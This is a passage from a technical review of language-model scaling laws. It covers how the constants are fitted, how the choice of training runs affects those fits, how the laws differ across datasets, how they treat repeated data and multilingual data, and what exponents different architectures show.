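Approach 3 has no parabola to go wrong, but many researchers regard it as unstable. The premature stop in the original Chinchilla fit is a good example of why. Czech and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that E, A and B enter the formula linearly, so only the exponents need a search:

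1. Pick a trial value for α and one for β.
2. For every run, compute x = 1/N^α and y = 1/D^β. The formula is now L = E + A·x + B·y, an ordinary linear regression, and least squares gives the best E, A and B directly.
3. Add up the squared errors that remain.
4. Do this for every pair on a grid of 32 values of α by 32 values of β, and keep the pair with the smallest total.
5. Refine α and β from there with a standard optimiser, recalculating E, A and B at every step.

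The grid has 1,024 points, which would allow only four values of each constant if it covered all five. In the earlier example, the error surface was 350 billion times as steep in one direction as in another. Searching only α and β reduces that ratio to about 11.

One study used each method to fit 9,216 noisy artificial datasets, drawn from a loss surface with unequal exponents and with sampling that drifted off-centre. The worst error in the allocation exponent a was 716% for Approach 2 and 296% for Approach 3, a search over five constants, when it started from a single random point. With the many starting points and logarithmic scaling that the Chinchilla paper specifies, the worst error for Approach 3 fell to 44%. A search over only two constants had a worst error of 34% and was typically about as accurate as Approach 3 with those settings. The test conditions were chosen to be hard for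 Approach 2, but even with equal exponents and perfect centring, where the parabola has no bias, its exponent estimates had about eight times the variance of the others.

The remedy finds the best fit reliably, but which fit is best depends on how errors are penalized. This choice produces the ranges that Czech and colleagues reported for the recovered Chinchilla runs. Squared errors give the highest floor and β, and the Huber penalty gives the lowest. The allocation exponent a only varies from 0.557 to 0.567, because α falls along with β in the Huber fit. Squared errors are the right choice if the noise is equally large at every scale, and Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence against equal noise in six real experiments.

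### Runs at a single tokens-per-parameter ratio

A better search for the constants can't make up for information missing from the runs. After the Chinchilla paper, many teams trained every model in a study at one fixed ratio, often 20 tokens per parameter. This is sensible for training a model, but *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) showed that it is a poor way to estimate the formula's constants.

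Suppose every run has D = kN. Substituting this into the additive form gives

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β.

Tokens have dropped out, and both terms are now powers of N. If α = β, they merge into one:

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

The runs determine the sum A + B/k^α but not A and B separately. For α = β = 0.31 and k = 20, any pair with A + 0.395·B = 558 fits equally well. The table compares three such pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters.

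| A | B | Loss above the floor, 20 billion tokens | Loss above the floor, 200 billion tokens | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0.905 | 0.774 | 1 |
| 500 | 147 | 0.905 | 0.857 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 906 | 0.905 | 0.609 | 130 |

All three sets of constants give the same loss at 20 tokens per parameter, for this model and any other size. With ten times the data, the first two differ by 0.08 nats, about as large as the whole size term for Chinchilla. The best ratio of tokens to parameters, (B/A)^(1/α) when the exponents are equal, ranges from one token for every 50 parameters to 130 tokens for each parameter. A study that trained only at 20 tokens per parameter could not distinguish the three sets.

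The exponents are seldom exactly equal, but a small gap between them does little to separate A from B. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio of the two terms varies as N^0.06, so it changes by only 18% when the model grows fifteenfold. Kricheli and colleagues measured the difficulty of separating A from B by the condition number, which is how much more sharply the data constrain one combination of the two than another. They proved that it grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. For the published exponents and a single ratio, they calculated that the confidence interval for A is about ten thousand times as wide as the one for the combined coefficient. They recommend that single-ratio studies report only the combined coefficient. Adding a term for an interaction between size and data would make the constants even harder to separate, since that term also becomes a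 power of N when the ratio is fixed.

### Testing varied ratios

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small transformers, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, on five text collections, including Wikipedia and the web-page collection C4. They compared two ways to choose the runs. In the first, which they call collinear, they trained ten model sizes at 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. In the second, they trained the same ten sizes on 12 fixed amounts of text, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens, so the ratio varied from well below 1 to about 55. They then fitted four scaling formulas, including the additive one, and measured the error on held-out runs with larger models or more tokens.

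Fits to runs with fixed amounts of text had lower held-out error than collinear fits in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, and the average held-out error fell from 0.237 to 0.156. The collinear fits matched their own training runs more closely, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

The 97.3% figure overstates the evidence. The 1,500 comparisons reuse the same trained models and vary the random starting points of the fit, so they amount to 50 combinations of text, formula and length of training. The design with varied ratios had the lower average error in 49 of them. The result also depends on which held-out runs are used. Away from the collinear design's ratios, the varied design won 98.7% of the time. On held-out runs just beyond the collinear design's own range, it won 72.1%, and on Wikipedia the two were about even. When Kricheli and colleagues cut both designs to the same number of runs,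 the varied design won 68.5% of comparisons on average for the additive formula, and on two specialised text collections it did no better than chance.

The theorem covers studies with one ratio, but the collinear design in this experiment had 12. Kricheli and colleagues checked whether the difficulty of separating A from B could by itself explain the wins with several ratios, and concluded that it could not. Part of the advantage may come from covering a wider range of data. A small preliminary test used higher collinear ratios, from 10 to 15, which are closer to what developers use. The varied design won 19 of the 30 comparisons, which could easily be due to chance.

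Fits that predicted better did not always have believable constants either. For models trained with the same code on the same Wikipedia text, one collinear fit of the additive formula implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.36, while the corresponding fit with varied ratios gave 0.68. The second fit also put the floor at zero, the lowest value the search allowed, but natural text can't have a floor of zero.

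The largest of these models is about a thousandth of Chinchilla's size, and Kricheli and colleagues looked for the effect in other people's larger runs. From five public releases with 984 fully trained models, they drew subsets with similar ratios and subsets with varied ratios. The varied subsets gave lower error only 47% of the time, but they did better when the difference in variety was larger. Each tenfold increase in their advantage on a measure of the spread of ratios raised the relative error of the similar-ratio subsets by 40%. When the analysis added five releases that record losses partway through training, the effect shrank to 4%, with an interval that includes zero. For models of around a billion parameters and above, the evidence is inconclusive.

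### An audit of 24 published studies

A team can check its planned ratios before it trains anything. Kricheli and colleagues' test takes each ratio k, computes k^(−β) using a value of β from earlier work, and finds the variance of the results. For a target condition number of 100, the variance must be at least

(1 + the average of k^(−2β))²/100.

At this target, the worst-determined combination of A and B has an interval about ten times as wide as the best-determined one. For β = 0.28 and a plan with ratios of 20 and 400, the values of ratio^(−β) are 0.432 and 0.187. Their variance is 0.0151, above the threshold of 0.0123, so the plan passes. With ratios of 20 and 100, the variance is 0.0061 and the plan fails. This test is a quick screen, and an exact calculation with the planned model sizes can overrule it. For typical sizes, the exact calculation also accepts ratios of 20 and 100. The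 recommended plan uses two ratios far apart, divides the runs evenly between them, and spaces the model sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale. The exact check should be done before the runs start.

They screened 206 candidate papers and found 24 that fitted a formula in both N and D and disclosed enough to recover the ratios. Eleven passed and 13 failed. The Chinchilla runs passed comfortably, with 151 distinct ratios from 0.036 to 341, because each equal-compute curve covers many ratios. The design that Approach 2 needs therefore also suits Approach 3. The reported constants can still be wrong after a pass, as they were in the original Chinchilla fit, which stopped too early.

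The study behind the MiniCPM models fails the test, because it trained at ratios from 10 to 60 and concluded that the best ratio was 192. A comparison of optimisers by their fitted exponents, which used ratios from 30 to 200, also fails. A study that fails the test can still make accurate forecasts. The developers of the OLMo models, who used four ratios from 20 to 200, predicted the task losses of two larger models to within 5.2% and 6.6%.

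The count of 11 to 13 passing studies depends on the fitting method. It rises to 14 if every study uses β = 0.28 instead of its own exponent, and falls to about 9 if runs are weighted as the underlying theory requires. Ten of the failing studies trained at more than one ratio of tokens to parameters, and nine of these would pass at a target of 10,000. The other three failing studies trained only at 100 tokens per parameter and fail at any target.

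One of those three is *DataDecide* (2025), in which Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which of several training datasets would be best for a larger model. Eight ways of extrapolating with scaling laws did no better than ranking the datasets by their results at one small size. The versions with two or three constants were among the best. Kricheli and colleagues point out that the version with five constants in N and D predicted the larger models with a relative error of 230.8%, against 6.5% for a simpler law in compute alone. This would be expected if the runs can't determine five constants. The tie with simple ranking also has another explanation. A scaling law can only beat the ranking when one dataset overtakes another as models grow, and the ranking's high accuracy implies that this happened rarely.

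### What published studies leave out

Readers can spot such problems only if the paper describes its methods. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a scaling law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released their measurements or trained models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or training operations. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Most did not check the fitted law in any meaningful way, and those that did mainly compared its predictions for larger models with measured results.

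Li and colleagues then varied these choices on three sets of runs: the recovered Chinchilla runs, a set by Porian and colleagues with up to 901 million parameters, and models of their own with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted law gave a best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 operations. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it gave a best ratio above 22. They chose these ranges to exclude the popular value of 20. Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters also changed the best ratio substantially.

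If the additive formula were exactly right and the runs plentiful and clean, fitting either half of the data should give about the same constants. The shift may come from noise, from a range of ratios too narrow to separate the two terms, or from a formula whose curvature is wrong in part of the range. Refitting alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart. Because of the shift, a best ratio close to the edge of the ratios a team trained at is suspect.

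The starting point of the search also affected the constants. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, a search that began at the published constants ended almost exactly where it started, although a search from a full grid of starting points found a better fit. Anyone who checked the Chinchilla paper in the first way would have reproduced its mistake. On Li and colleagues' own models, the full grid gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's, which they took as a sign of many local minima, points where a search stops because every small step makes the fit worse. Changing the penalty for errors made less difference, though the recommended amounts of data still varied widely. Estimating the number of operations as 6ND instead of counting them in detail had no visible effect.

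Deciding which runs to exclude is also a judgement. When Liu and Gore fitted their own formula to the 245 recovered runs, they dropped the ten or so with the fewest tokens, arguing that such short training had not yet settled into a power law. Their error increased if they dropped fewer runs or many more. Their reason is plausible, but choosing the cut-off by how well the remaining runs fit makes that fit weaker evidence for the formula.

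### Choosing runs to pin down the forecast

A small number of runs can be enough if they are the right ones. Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* with 14 measurements of the lowest loss at different compute budgets. They fitted a constant floor plus a power-law term in compute to two sets of four of these points. One set gave a curve close to the fit for all 14, and the other gave a clearly different curve.

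This suggests choosing each new run according to what it would add. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a method that keeps several sets of constants that all fit the runs so far and measures how much their forecasts differ at the scale of interest. For each candidate run, the method estimates how much the result would reduce these differences and the uncertainty within each fit, then divides by a power of the compute the run needs. The team trains the best candidate, refits and repeats. Across 65 varied scaling laws, this often came close to the accuracy of a fit to all available runs with about 10% of the compute. Standard experimental design methods did worse, partly because they work from a single best fit and so don't account for the differences between fits that look equally good.

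Jha and colleagues use a related method that starts with small runs, gradually moves to larger ones, and uses a statistical model to predict the results of the missing runs. With 1% of the full grid's compute, their forecasts stayed within 1.6% on average of the full grid's forecast, even at 10^29 operations. No losses have been measured at that scale, so the 1.6% measures agreement with the same formula fitted to the full grid, and the accuracy of either forecast is unknown.

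## Across datasets and with repeated data

Even with well-chosen runs and a converged fit, the constants describe only one body of text. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, so the loss floor should differ between, say, court rulings and computer code. The exponents and the best tokens-per-parameter ratio may differ too, which would matter more to developers.

### Early comparisons

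Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) compared web text from C4 with code from GitHub at four compute budgets between 10^19 and 10^21 operations. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on code. Extrapolating to Gopher's budget, almost 600 times the largest one tested, gives a best size of 73 billion parameters for C4 and 59 billion for code. They took the similarity as a sign that their results don't depend on the dataset, as long as training doesn't repeat the data.

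In 2024 DeepSeek compared three datasets using one training pipeline. It got a = 0.524 on the newest version of its own data, 0.450 on an older version, and 0.578 on the public web collection OpenWebText2. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, with DeepSeek added in later editions) reports that the 0.524 value came from eight budgets between 10^17 and 3 × 10^20 operations, with ten combinations of model size and data at each. The best tokens-per-parameter ratio grows as compute to the power 1 − 2a, so over a thousandfold increase in compute it doubles on the older data and falls to about a third on OpenWebText2. Some of this spread may come from the method, since Czech and colleagues found off-centre sampling in DeepSeek's curves, which can distort the allocation exponents.

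Both comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because they give only allocation exponents, which don't show how the five constants change with the training text.

### Twenty-three versions of the same web text

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fitted all five constants on 23 datasets, all made from about 3 trillion tokens of English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For 14 of the datasets, they applied common cleaning steps one after another and kept the text from each stage. These steps remove offensive pages, badly formatted pages and near-duplicates, or select pages by sentence length or by PageRank, a score based on links from other pages. For the other nine, a small language model rewrote pages as encyclopedia-style articles, lists of questions and answers, or textbook chapters,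 which the team used alone or mixed with the original text.

The team trained over 100 models on each dataset, more than 2,000 in all, with the same architecture and training settings. Models trained on the filtered datasets had 100 million to 8 billion parameters and used up to 40 billion tokens. Models trained on the rewritten datasets had up to 3 billion parameters and used up to 200 billion tokens. No run repeated any text. The team ran the same tests on every model, including tests on held-out web pages and on English text from sources such as books, patents and Wikipedia.

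All five constants moved. The table gives the published fits for the starting text and four filtered versions.

| Training text | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting web text | 0.35 | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 |
| Without offensive pages | 0.16 | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 |
| Also without badly formatted pages | 0.50 | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 |
| Same, high PageRank only | 0.36 | 1,959 | 0.30 | 210 | 0.16 |
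| Same, exact duplicates removed | 0.05 | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 |

More cleaning did not steadily improve the constants. The size exponent α rose when the team removed offensive pages and fell when they removed badly formatted ones. A varied by a factor of six and B by a factor of ten. The allocation exponent a was 0.477 for the starting text and between 0.299 and 0.336 for the four filtered versions, so on the filtered text most extra compute should go into more tokens. At the budget of the largest Llama 3.1 model, the best tokens-per-parameter ratio differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

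That last figure is an extrapolation, because the Llama budget is at least 20,000 times the compute of any run on the filtered datasets. The best ratio grows as compute to the power 0.045 for the starting text and 0.402 for the text without offensive pages. The gap between the two therefore widens about 34-fold between the largest runs and the Llama budget, and nobody has trained models at that scale to check it.

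The published constants also can't describe loss in nats per token. For a model with 100 million parameters and 1 billion tokens, the constants for the starting text give 0.35 + 8.4 + 13.1, or about 22, while guessing at random among the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of 11.8 nats. The numbers make more sense as perplexities, since a perplexity of 22 is a loss of 3.1 nats, which is plausible for such a small model. If so, Ardalani and colleagues fitted the additive form to e^L instead of L. That wouldn't invalidate the allocation exponents, because perplexity and loss reach their minimum at the same model size, but the values of E, α and β wouldn't be comparable with Chinchilla's.

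A and α rise and fall together across the filtered datasets, as do B and β. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, is 0.88 for the first pair and 0.96 for the second. Ardalani and colleagues describe this as a tension, with a better exponent accompanied by a worse coefficient. But refits of the Chinchilla runs showed the same pattern with no change of text, so the pattern may only reflect uncertain fits. Very short runs may have made the fits less stable. Each training step used about a million tokens, so the models trained on 100 million tokens took only about 100 steps.

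The team repeated the analysis with a more stable fitting method, and the differences between datasets remained. This is decent evidence that cleaning the text changes the scaling law, but much weaker evidence for any particular exponent.

### A smaller change of text

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell University also changed only the text. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the web collection FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, its heavily filtered educational subset, and fitted the additive form to the runs that used each token once. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their constants at 10^19 operations, about the compute of their largest single-pass runs.

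| | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.838 | 1.686 |
| A | 217 | 601 |
| α | 0.300 | 0.362 |
| B | 4,964 | 8,776 |
| β | 0.427 | 0.459 |
| Best model size | 423 million | 442 million |
| Best tokens per parameter | 9.3 | 8.5 |

A nearly tripled and α rose by a fifth, yet the best model size changed by only 4%. The additive form fitted both datasets very well, accounting for 99.8% of the variation in loss (R² = 0.998). The allocation exponent a is 0.588 for FineWeb and 0.559 for FineWeb-Edu, so the recommended model sizes move apart slowly as compute grows. The best split therefore transfers well between these two datasets, even though the constants transfer badly. The much larger differences in Ardalani and colleagues' QualityPajama study come mostly from extrapolating much further with less certain exponents.

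### Whether the sum fits each dataset

Ardalani and colleagues tested the additive form on 299 pairs of a training set and a test set, with about 40 runs per pair. In 59% of the pairs, the fit put the floor below 0.1, which they count as a failure because natural text is not that predictable. The failure rate was 92 to 100% when the test text was code, foreign-language text or academic papers, and 0 to 23% when it was general text such as books and web pages. The fit failed in 82% of pairs with fewer than 30 runs and in 26% of those with more than 45. Even with training and test text from the same source, the fitted floor fell to zero unless the grid of runs reached 2 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens.

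These are mostly failures to determine the floor, and the formula can still track the losses well. The team added a penalty that pulls E towards a rough estimate based on how often each token occurs in the two texts. This cut the failures to 3.3% and gave an average R² of 0.92 on held-out runs. But the estimate includes a factor of 0.05 that the team chose to match the observed losses, so the resulting floors are partly assumed.

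They also ran a direct check for interaction. They fitted a curve in N at each fixed D, and a curve in D at each fixed N. Additivity requires the same constants in every slice, but A and α drifted with D, and B and β drifted with N, though more weakly. This led them to try a formula with two extra constants:

L = E + A·D^(γ₁)/N^α + B·N^(γ₂)/D^β.

The extended formula reduces to the additive form when γ₁ = γ₂ = 0. γ₁ was negative for general test text, so the size term shrinks as data grows, but positive for mathematics, code and foreign languages. On the team's 100-point scale for accuracy and stability, the extended formula scored 71.8, the additive form with the penalty on E scored 71.2, and the plain additive form scored 60.4. The team kept the additive form because it was simpler.

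The drift is suggestive, but each slice has few runs, and changes in A and α can offset each other in the fit. If the fitted values are perplexities, some drift should appear even when the loss is additive. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the terms that add in the loss multiply in perplexity, and more data shrinks the effect of model size. This would give a negative γ₁, as in the fits on general text. It can't explain the positive values on specialised text, which may reflect the mismatch between training and test text.

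### Which comparisons between texts are valid

In the Chinchilla study's comparison, losses ranged from about 2 to 3.2 nats per token on C4 but stayed below 1 on GitHub code. Much of code is easier to predict, so the lower losses don't mean the code models are better.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, derive what the floor contains. Let p be the true distribution of the test text and q the predictions of a model with unlimited parameters and unlimited training data. The loss that remains is

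H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the test text, the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using q when the true distribution is p. If the training text differs from the test text, this term may never reach zero, however large the model or dataset. The loss floor therefore depends on both texts, and filtering the training text can lower it just by making that text more like the test text.

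Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. If a tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, each token carries more information, so equally good predictions of the same passage give a higher loss per token. Measuring loss per byte or per character avoids this problem.

If a change of test multiplies the loss by a constant, as switching from nats to bits does, E, A and B are multiplied by that constant, and the exponents and the best split stay the same. If it only adds a constant to the loss, only E changes. A new tokenizer also changes the number of tokens in the same training text, so it changes B and the best number of tokens per parameter even if the best amount of text stays the same.

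These rules assume that a new test set affects every model equally, which is often false. Ardalani and colleagues ranked their 14 filtered datasets by each constant and compared the rankings across test sets. The average rank correlation was only 0.32 to 0.46, versus 0.54 to 0.91 for the rewritten datasets. The safest comparison is therefore between predicted losses on the same test text, at scales where the team trained models.

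### Mixtures of sources

Shukor and colleagues, from Apple and Sorbonne University, treat the mixture of training sources as another variable in the formula. Let h_i be the share of training tokens that comes from source i. Their simpler law is

L = E + 1/(Σ C_i·h_i^(γ_i)) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

In one law, the mixture changes only the floor, so the best mixture is the same for every model size and amount of data. The joint law also makes A and B depend on the mixture shares, so the best mixture can change with scale, but it keeps α and β fixed. In both laws, the loss for any given mixture is still a sum with separate terms for N and D.

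The team fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of seven sources, and predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The average error was 1.39% for the simpler law and 1.30% for the joint law. The simpler law was more accurate on five of the seven sources, but its error on Wikipedia was 4.45%, compared with 2.09% for the joint law. Letting α and β also depend on the mixture lowered the average error slightly, to 1.21%.

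This isn't strong evidence against the finding that text quality changes the exponents. An error of 1.3% on a loss of 2.5 nats is about 0.03 nats, and under the refitted constants, doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower its loss by less than that. Several different sets of exponents could predict losses that accurately over this range. The result does show that one pair of exponents is good enough for choosing a mixture at a few times the size of the fitted models. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss had a lower average loss than models trained with equal shares or with the collection's original shares.

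*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) proposes a law that models the data mixture and model capacity jointly. Its mixtures led to better benchmark results than the alternatives on models with up to 55 billion parameters. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), mixtures selected with a regression model gave lower test perplexity than those from Shukor and colleagues' simpler law in all the settings tested. These comparisons test only the ranking of mixtures, so they don't by themselves show that the underlying formula for N and D is right.

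### Counting tokens from other languages

For multilingual models, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, keep the sum and change what D counts. They ran 774 experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To predict the loss in a target language, they replace D with

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i·S(D_i) + τ_other·S(D_other).

D_t is the number of training tokens in the target language. The D_i are the token counts for the three languages that most often accompany it in training, and D_other is the count for everything else. The weights τ measure how much a token from another language helps. With a weight of 0.2, five Portuguese tokens would count as one Spanish token when the target is Spanish. S reduces the value of repeated tokens.

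On models trained in one language, the new law and the Chinchilla form predicted randomly held-out runs about equally well, with R² of 0.92 for the new law and 0.94 for the Chinchilla form. On held-out model sizes, which included the largest, the new law scored 0.88 and the Chinchilla form 0.68. The curves of best loss against compute were nearly parallel for the six languages, which suggests that the exponents are similar. On multilingual models, the new law scored 0.98 on random runs and 0.89 on held-out sizes, while the Chinchilla form scored 0.64 and −0.99. A negative score means that predicting the average loss would have been more accurate. The multilingual comparison is harsh on the Chinchilla form because D included only tokens in the target language and left out most of the training data, but it shows that the form can fail badly just because D includes the wrong tokens.

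Longpre and colleagues also fitted a law for the number of languages, K:

L = E + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D_t^β.

They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Going from one language to ten multiplies the size term by 1.29 and the data term by 0.91, so each language needs slightly more model capacity and slightly less of its own text. They estimate that a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens to serve four times as many languages without losing quality in any of them. K changes the coefficients but not the exponents, and for any fixed K the formula is still a sum.

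### Effective data for repeated text

Many languages have too little text for a large model, so developers train on the same text for several passes, called epochs. Even Chinchilla trained on its Wikipedia data 3.4 times and its largest web collection 1.24 times, so roughly 9% of its 1.4 trillion tokens were repeats. The additive form counts a repeated token as if it were new.

Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), proposed replacing D with an amount of effective data. Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra passes after the first. Then

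D̂ = U·[1 + R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))].

The constant R\* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The first extra passes are worth almost as much as new text, later ones are worth less and less, and D̂ can never exceed U·(1 + R\*). The formula is a smooth version of a geometric sum. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that if each pass is worth (1 − δ) times the previous one, n passes are worth U·(1 − (1 − δ)^n)/δ in total.

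Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text, after which the gains faded. Lovelace and colleagues later fitted the formula to their FineWeb runs and got R\* = 7.75, which makes four epochs worth 3.5 epochs of new text, 16 epochs worth 7.6, and any number of epochs worth at most 8.75.

Replacing D with D̂ keeps the loss a sum of separate size and data terms, since D̂ depends only on the data. Muennighoff and colleagues' full law also replaces N with an effective number of parameters, which grows more slowly once the model is larger than the best size for U tokens. The size term then depends on the amount of data too, so the two terms are no longer separate.

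### A penalty for overfitting

More repetition can make the loss worse, because a model may overfit, memorising details of the training text that don't help on new text. Neither version of the 2023 law allows for this. Lovelace and colleagues measured the effect with up to 16 epochs on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. They fitted the additive form to single-epoch runs and froze its five constants. They then predicted the losses of the longer runs as if every repeated token were new, and calculated how far the true losses lay above the predictions. The gap grew faster than linearly with the number of extra passes, and was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets.

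Their simplest law adds this gap as a separate term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U.

Repeated tokens reduce the data term as much as new tokens do, but each extra pass also adds a penalty that depends on the number of parameters per unique token. One version of the penalty, P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ, has four constants, so it can scale differently with the number of extra passes R, parameters N and unique tokens U. Fitting it on FineWeb gave δ = 1.68, so doubling the number of extra passes more than triples the penalty.

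The table applies the fitted constants to a model with 500 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, a combination in their grid. The last column uses the four-constant penalty.

| Epochs | Loss, repeats counted as new | Loss, effective data | Loss, overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 3.57 |
| 8 | 3.15 | 3.28 | 3.77 |
| 16 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 5.17 |

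With the penalty, the predicted loss is lowest between four and eight epochs, and by 16 it is higher than after one. The other two predictions keep falling. On all the multi-epoch runs, the effective-data law had an R² of 0.58, compared with 0.95 for the penalty with one constant and 0.99 for the penalty with four.

With the penalty, the loss is no longer a sum of separate terms for model size and data. N and U multiply each other inside the penalty, so the damage from a larger model depends on how much text there is. When R = 0, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to Chinchilla's. The interaction therefore applies only to repeated text, and the penalty's good fit is not evidence for or against an interaction when every token is new.

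This changes how a developer with limited text should use compute. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the Chinchilla formula predicts the lowest loss for a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs. The 2023 law predicts it for 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and the penalty law for 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained all three models and got losses of 3.02, 2.96 and 2.88 nats, respectively. In two tests with less compute, the penalty law's choice also had the lowest loss, by 0.01 to 0.10 nats. Repeat runs of two configurations differed by about 0.002 nats or less, so most of these gaps are too large to be noise. The 2.2-billion-parameter model is twice as large as any in the fit, so its result is also a modest test of extrapolation.

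### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every training step, which discourages memorising. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the one-constant penalty P from 0.023 to 0.007, and raising it to 3.0 cut P to 0.0008. Switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu changed P by only 5%. In these experiments, then, the penalty for repeating data depended much more on the training recipe than on the choice between the two web datasets.

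With one epoch of training, however, strong weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget. The fitted floor, E, rose from 1.84 nats to 2.05 at a weight decay of 1.0 and to 2.79 at 3.0. The text was the same in each case, so the fitted E is not simply the entropy of the text.

The best setting therefore depends on how scarce the text is. With 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues predicted that a decay of 1.0 would overtake 0.1 at about 3.2 × 10^18 operations. Near that budget, the two settings gave similar results. At 10^19 operations, a decay of 1.0 reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for 0.1, a difference of 0.13 nats. Strong decay also made the effective-data law much more accurate, with an R² of 0.95 on the multi-epoch runs, presumably because it reduced overfitting, which the law doesn't account for.

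### The 2023 runs again

Lovelace and colleagues then tested their law on 158 runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, with up to 64 epochs on C4. These models had a different architecture and tokenizer, and the team had not used the runs to develop the law. They refitted all the constants, including those of the additive form. On the runs that repeated data, the R² was 0.84 for effective data alone, 0.87 for effective data and effective parameters together, 0.94 for the one-constant penalty and 0.96 for the four-constant penalty.

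The penalty had the same form as on FineWeb but different constants. P was 0.0029, an eighth of its FineWeb value, and δ fell from 1.68 to 1.04, so the penalty grew almost in proportion to the number of extra passes. Nobody could have used the FineWeb constants to predict when these models would start to overfit. The law for repetition is also far from settled. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites several other 2026 papers on repeating or mixing scarce data.

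The same reanalysis explains why the two teams gave opposite advice. Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended smaller models and more epochs, used constants based on the Chinchilla study's C4 runs instead of fitting the additive form to their own single-epoch runs. Although both teams trained on C4, those constants gave an R² of only 0.71 on the 29 single-epoch runs. A refit raised it to 0.99.

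The effective-parameter term had been compensating for the poor starting constants. With the published constants, its R\* for parameters was 5.3, so extra parameters soon lost their value. After the refit, R\* was 3,294, which effectively removed the term, and the recommendation reversed to larger models and fewer epochs. The constants did not transfer even though the dataset had the same name, which Lovelace and colleagues attributed to differences in tokenization, preprocessing and training code.

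## Across model architectures

A network's architecture is what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers. The additive form has no term for architecture, and N is only a count of parameters, so for a given N and D, a change in architecture can affect the predicted loss only through the five constants. Researchers have often measured how the constants change with architecture, but they have seldom checked whether the additive form still fits.

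### Published exponents

Czech and colleagues collected allocation exponents from 14 studies of models for text, images, sound, DNA, proteins and games. Ten used Approach 2, the parabola method, which doesn't involve the additive form, though the audio model in this group also has published additive constants. Two fitted all five constants of the additive form. The other two used an older method from Kaplan and colleagues that estimates the size and data exponents separately. The table gives a selection. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network runs for each token.

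| Model | Method | a | b | β/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, transformer (xLSTM study) | Approach 2 | 0.575 | 0.424 | 1.36 |
| Text, recurrent (xLSTM) | Approach 2 | 0.547 | 0.417 | 1.31 |
| Text, transformer (Olmo study) | Approach 3 | 0.458 | 0.542 | 0.85 |
| Text, hybrid (Olmo study) | Approach 3 | 0.492 | 0.508 | 0.97 |
| Text, recurrent (Olmo study) | Approach 3 | 0.554 | 0.446 | 1.24 |
| Text, diffusion | Approach 2 | 0.589 | 0.411 | 1.43 |
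| Images and text, early fusion | Approach 3 | 0.526 | 0.473 | 1.11 |
| Images and text, late fusion | Approach 3 | 0.636 | 0.462 | 1.38 |
| Images and text, mixture-of-experts | Approach 3 | 0.361 | 0.656 | 0.55 |
| Multimodal, language loss | Approach 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Multimodal, vision loss | Approach 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Audio and text | Approach 2 | 0.367 | 0.579 | 0.63 |
| Health records | Approach 2 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
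| DNA, transformer | Approach 2 | 0.552 | 0.551 | 1.00 |
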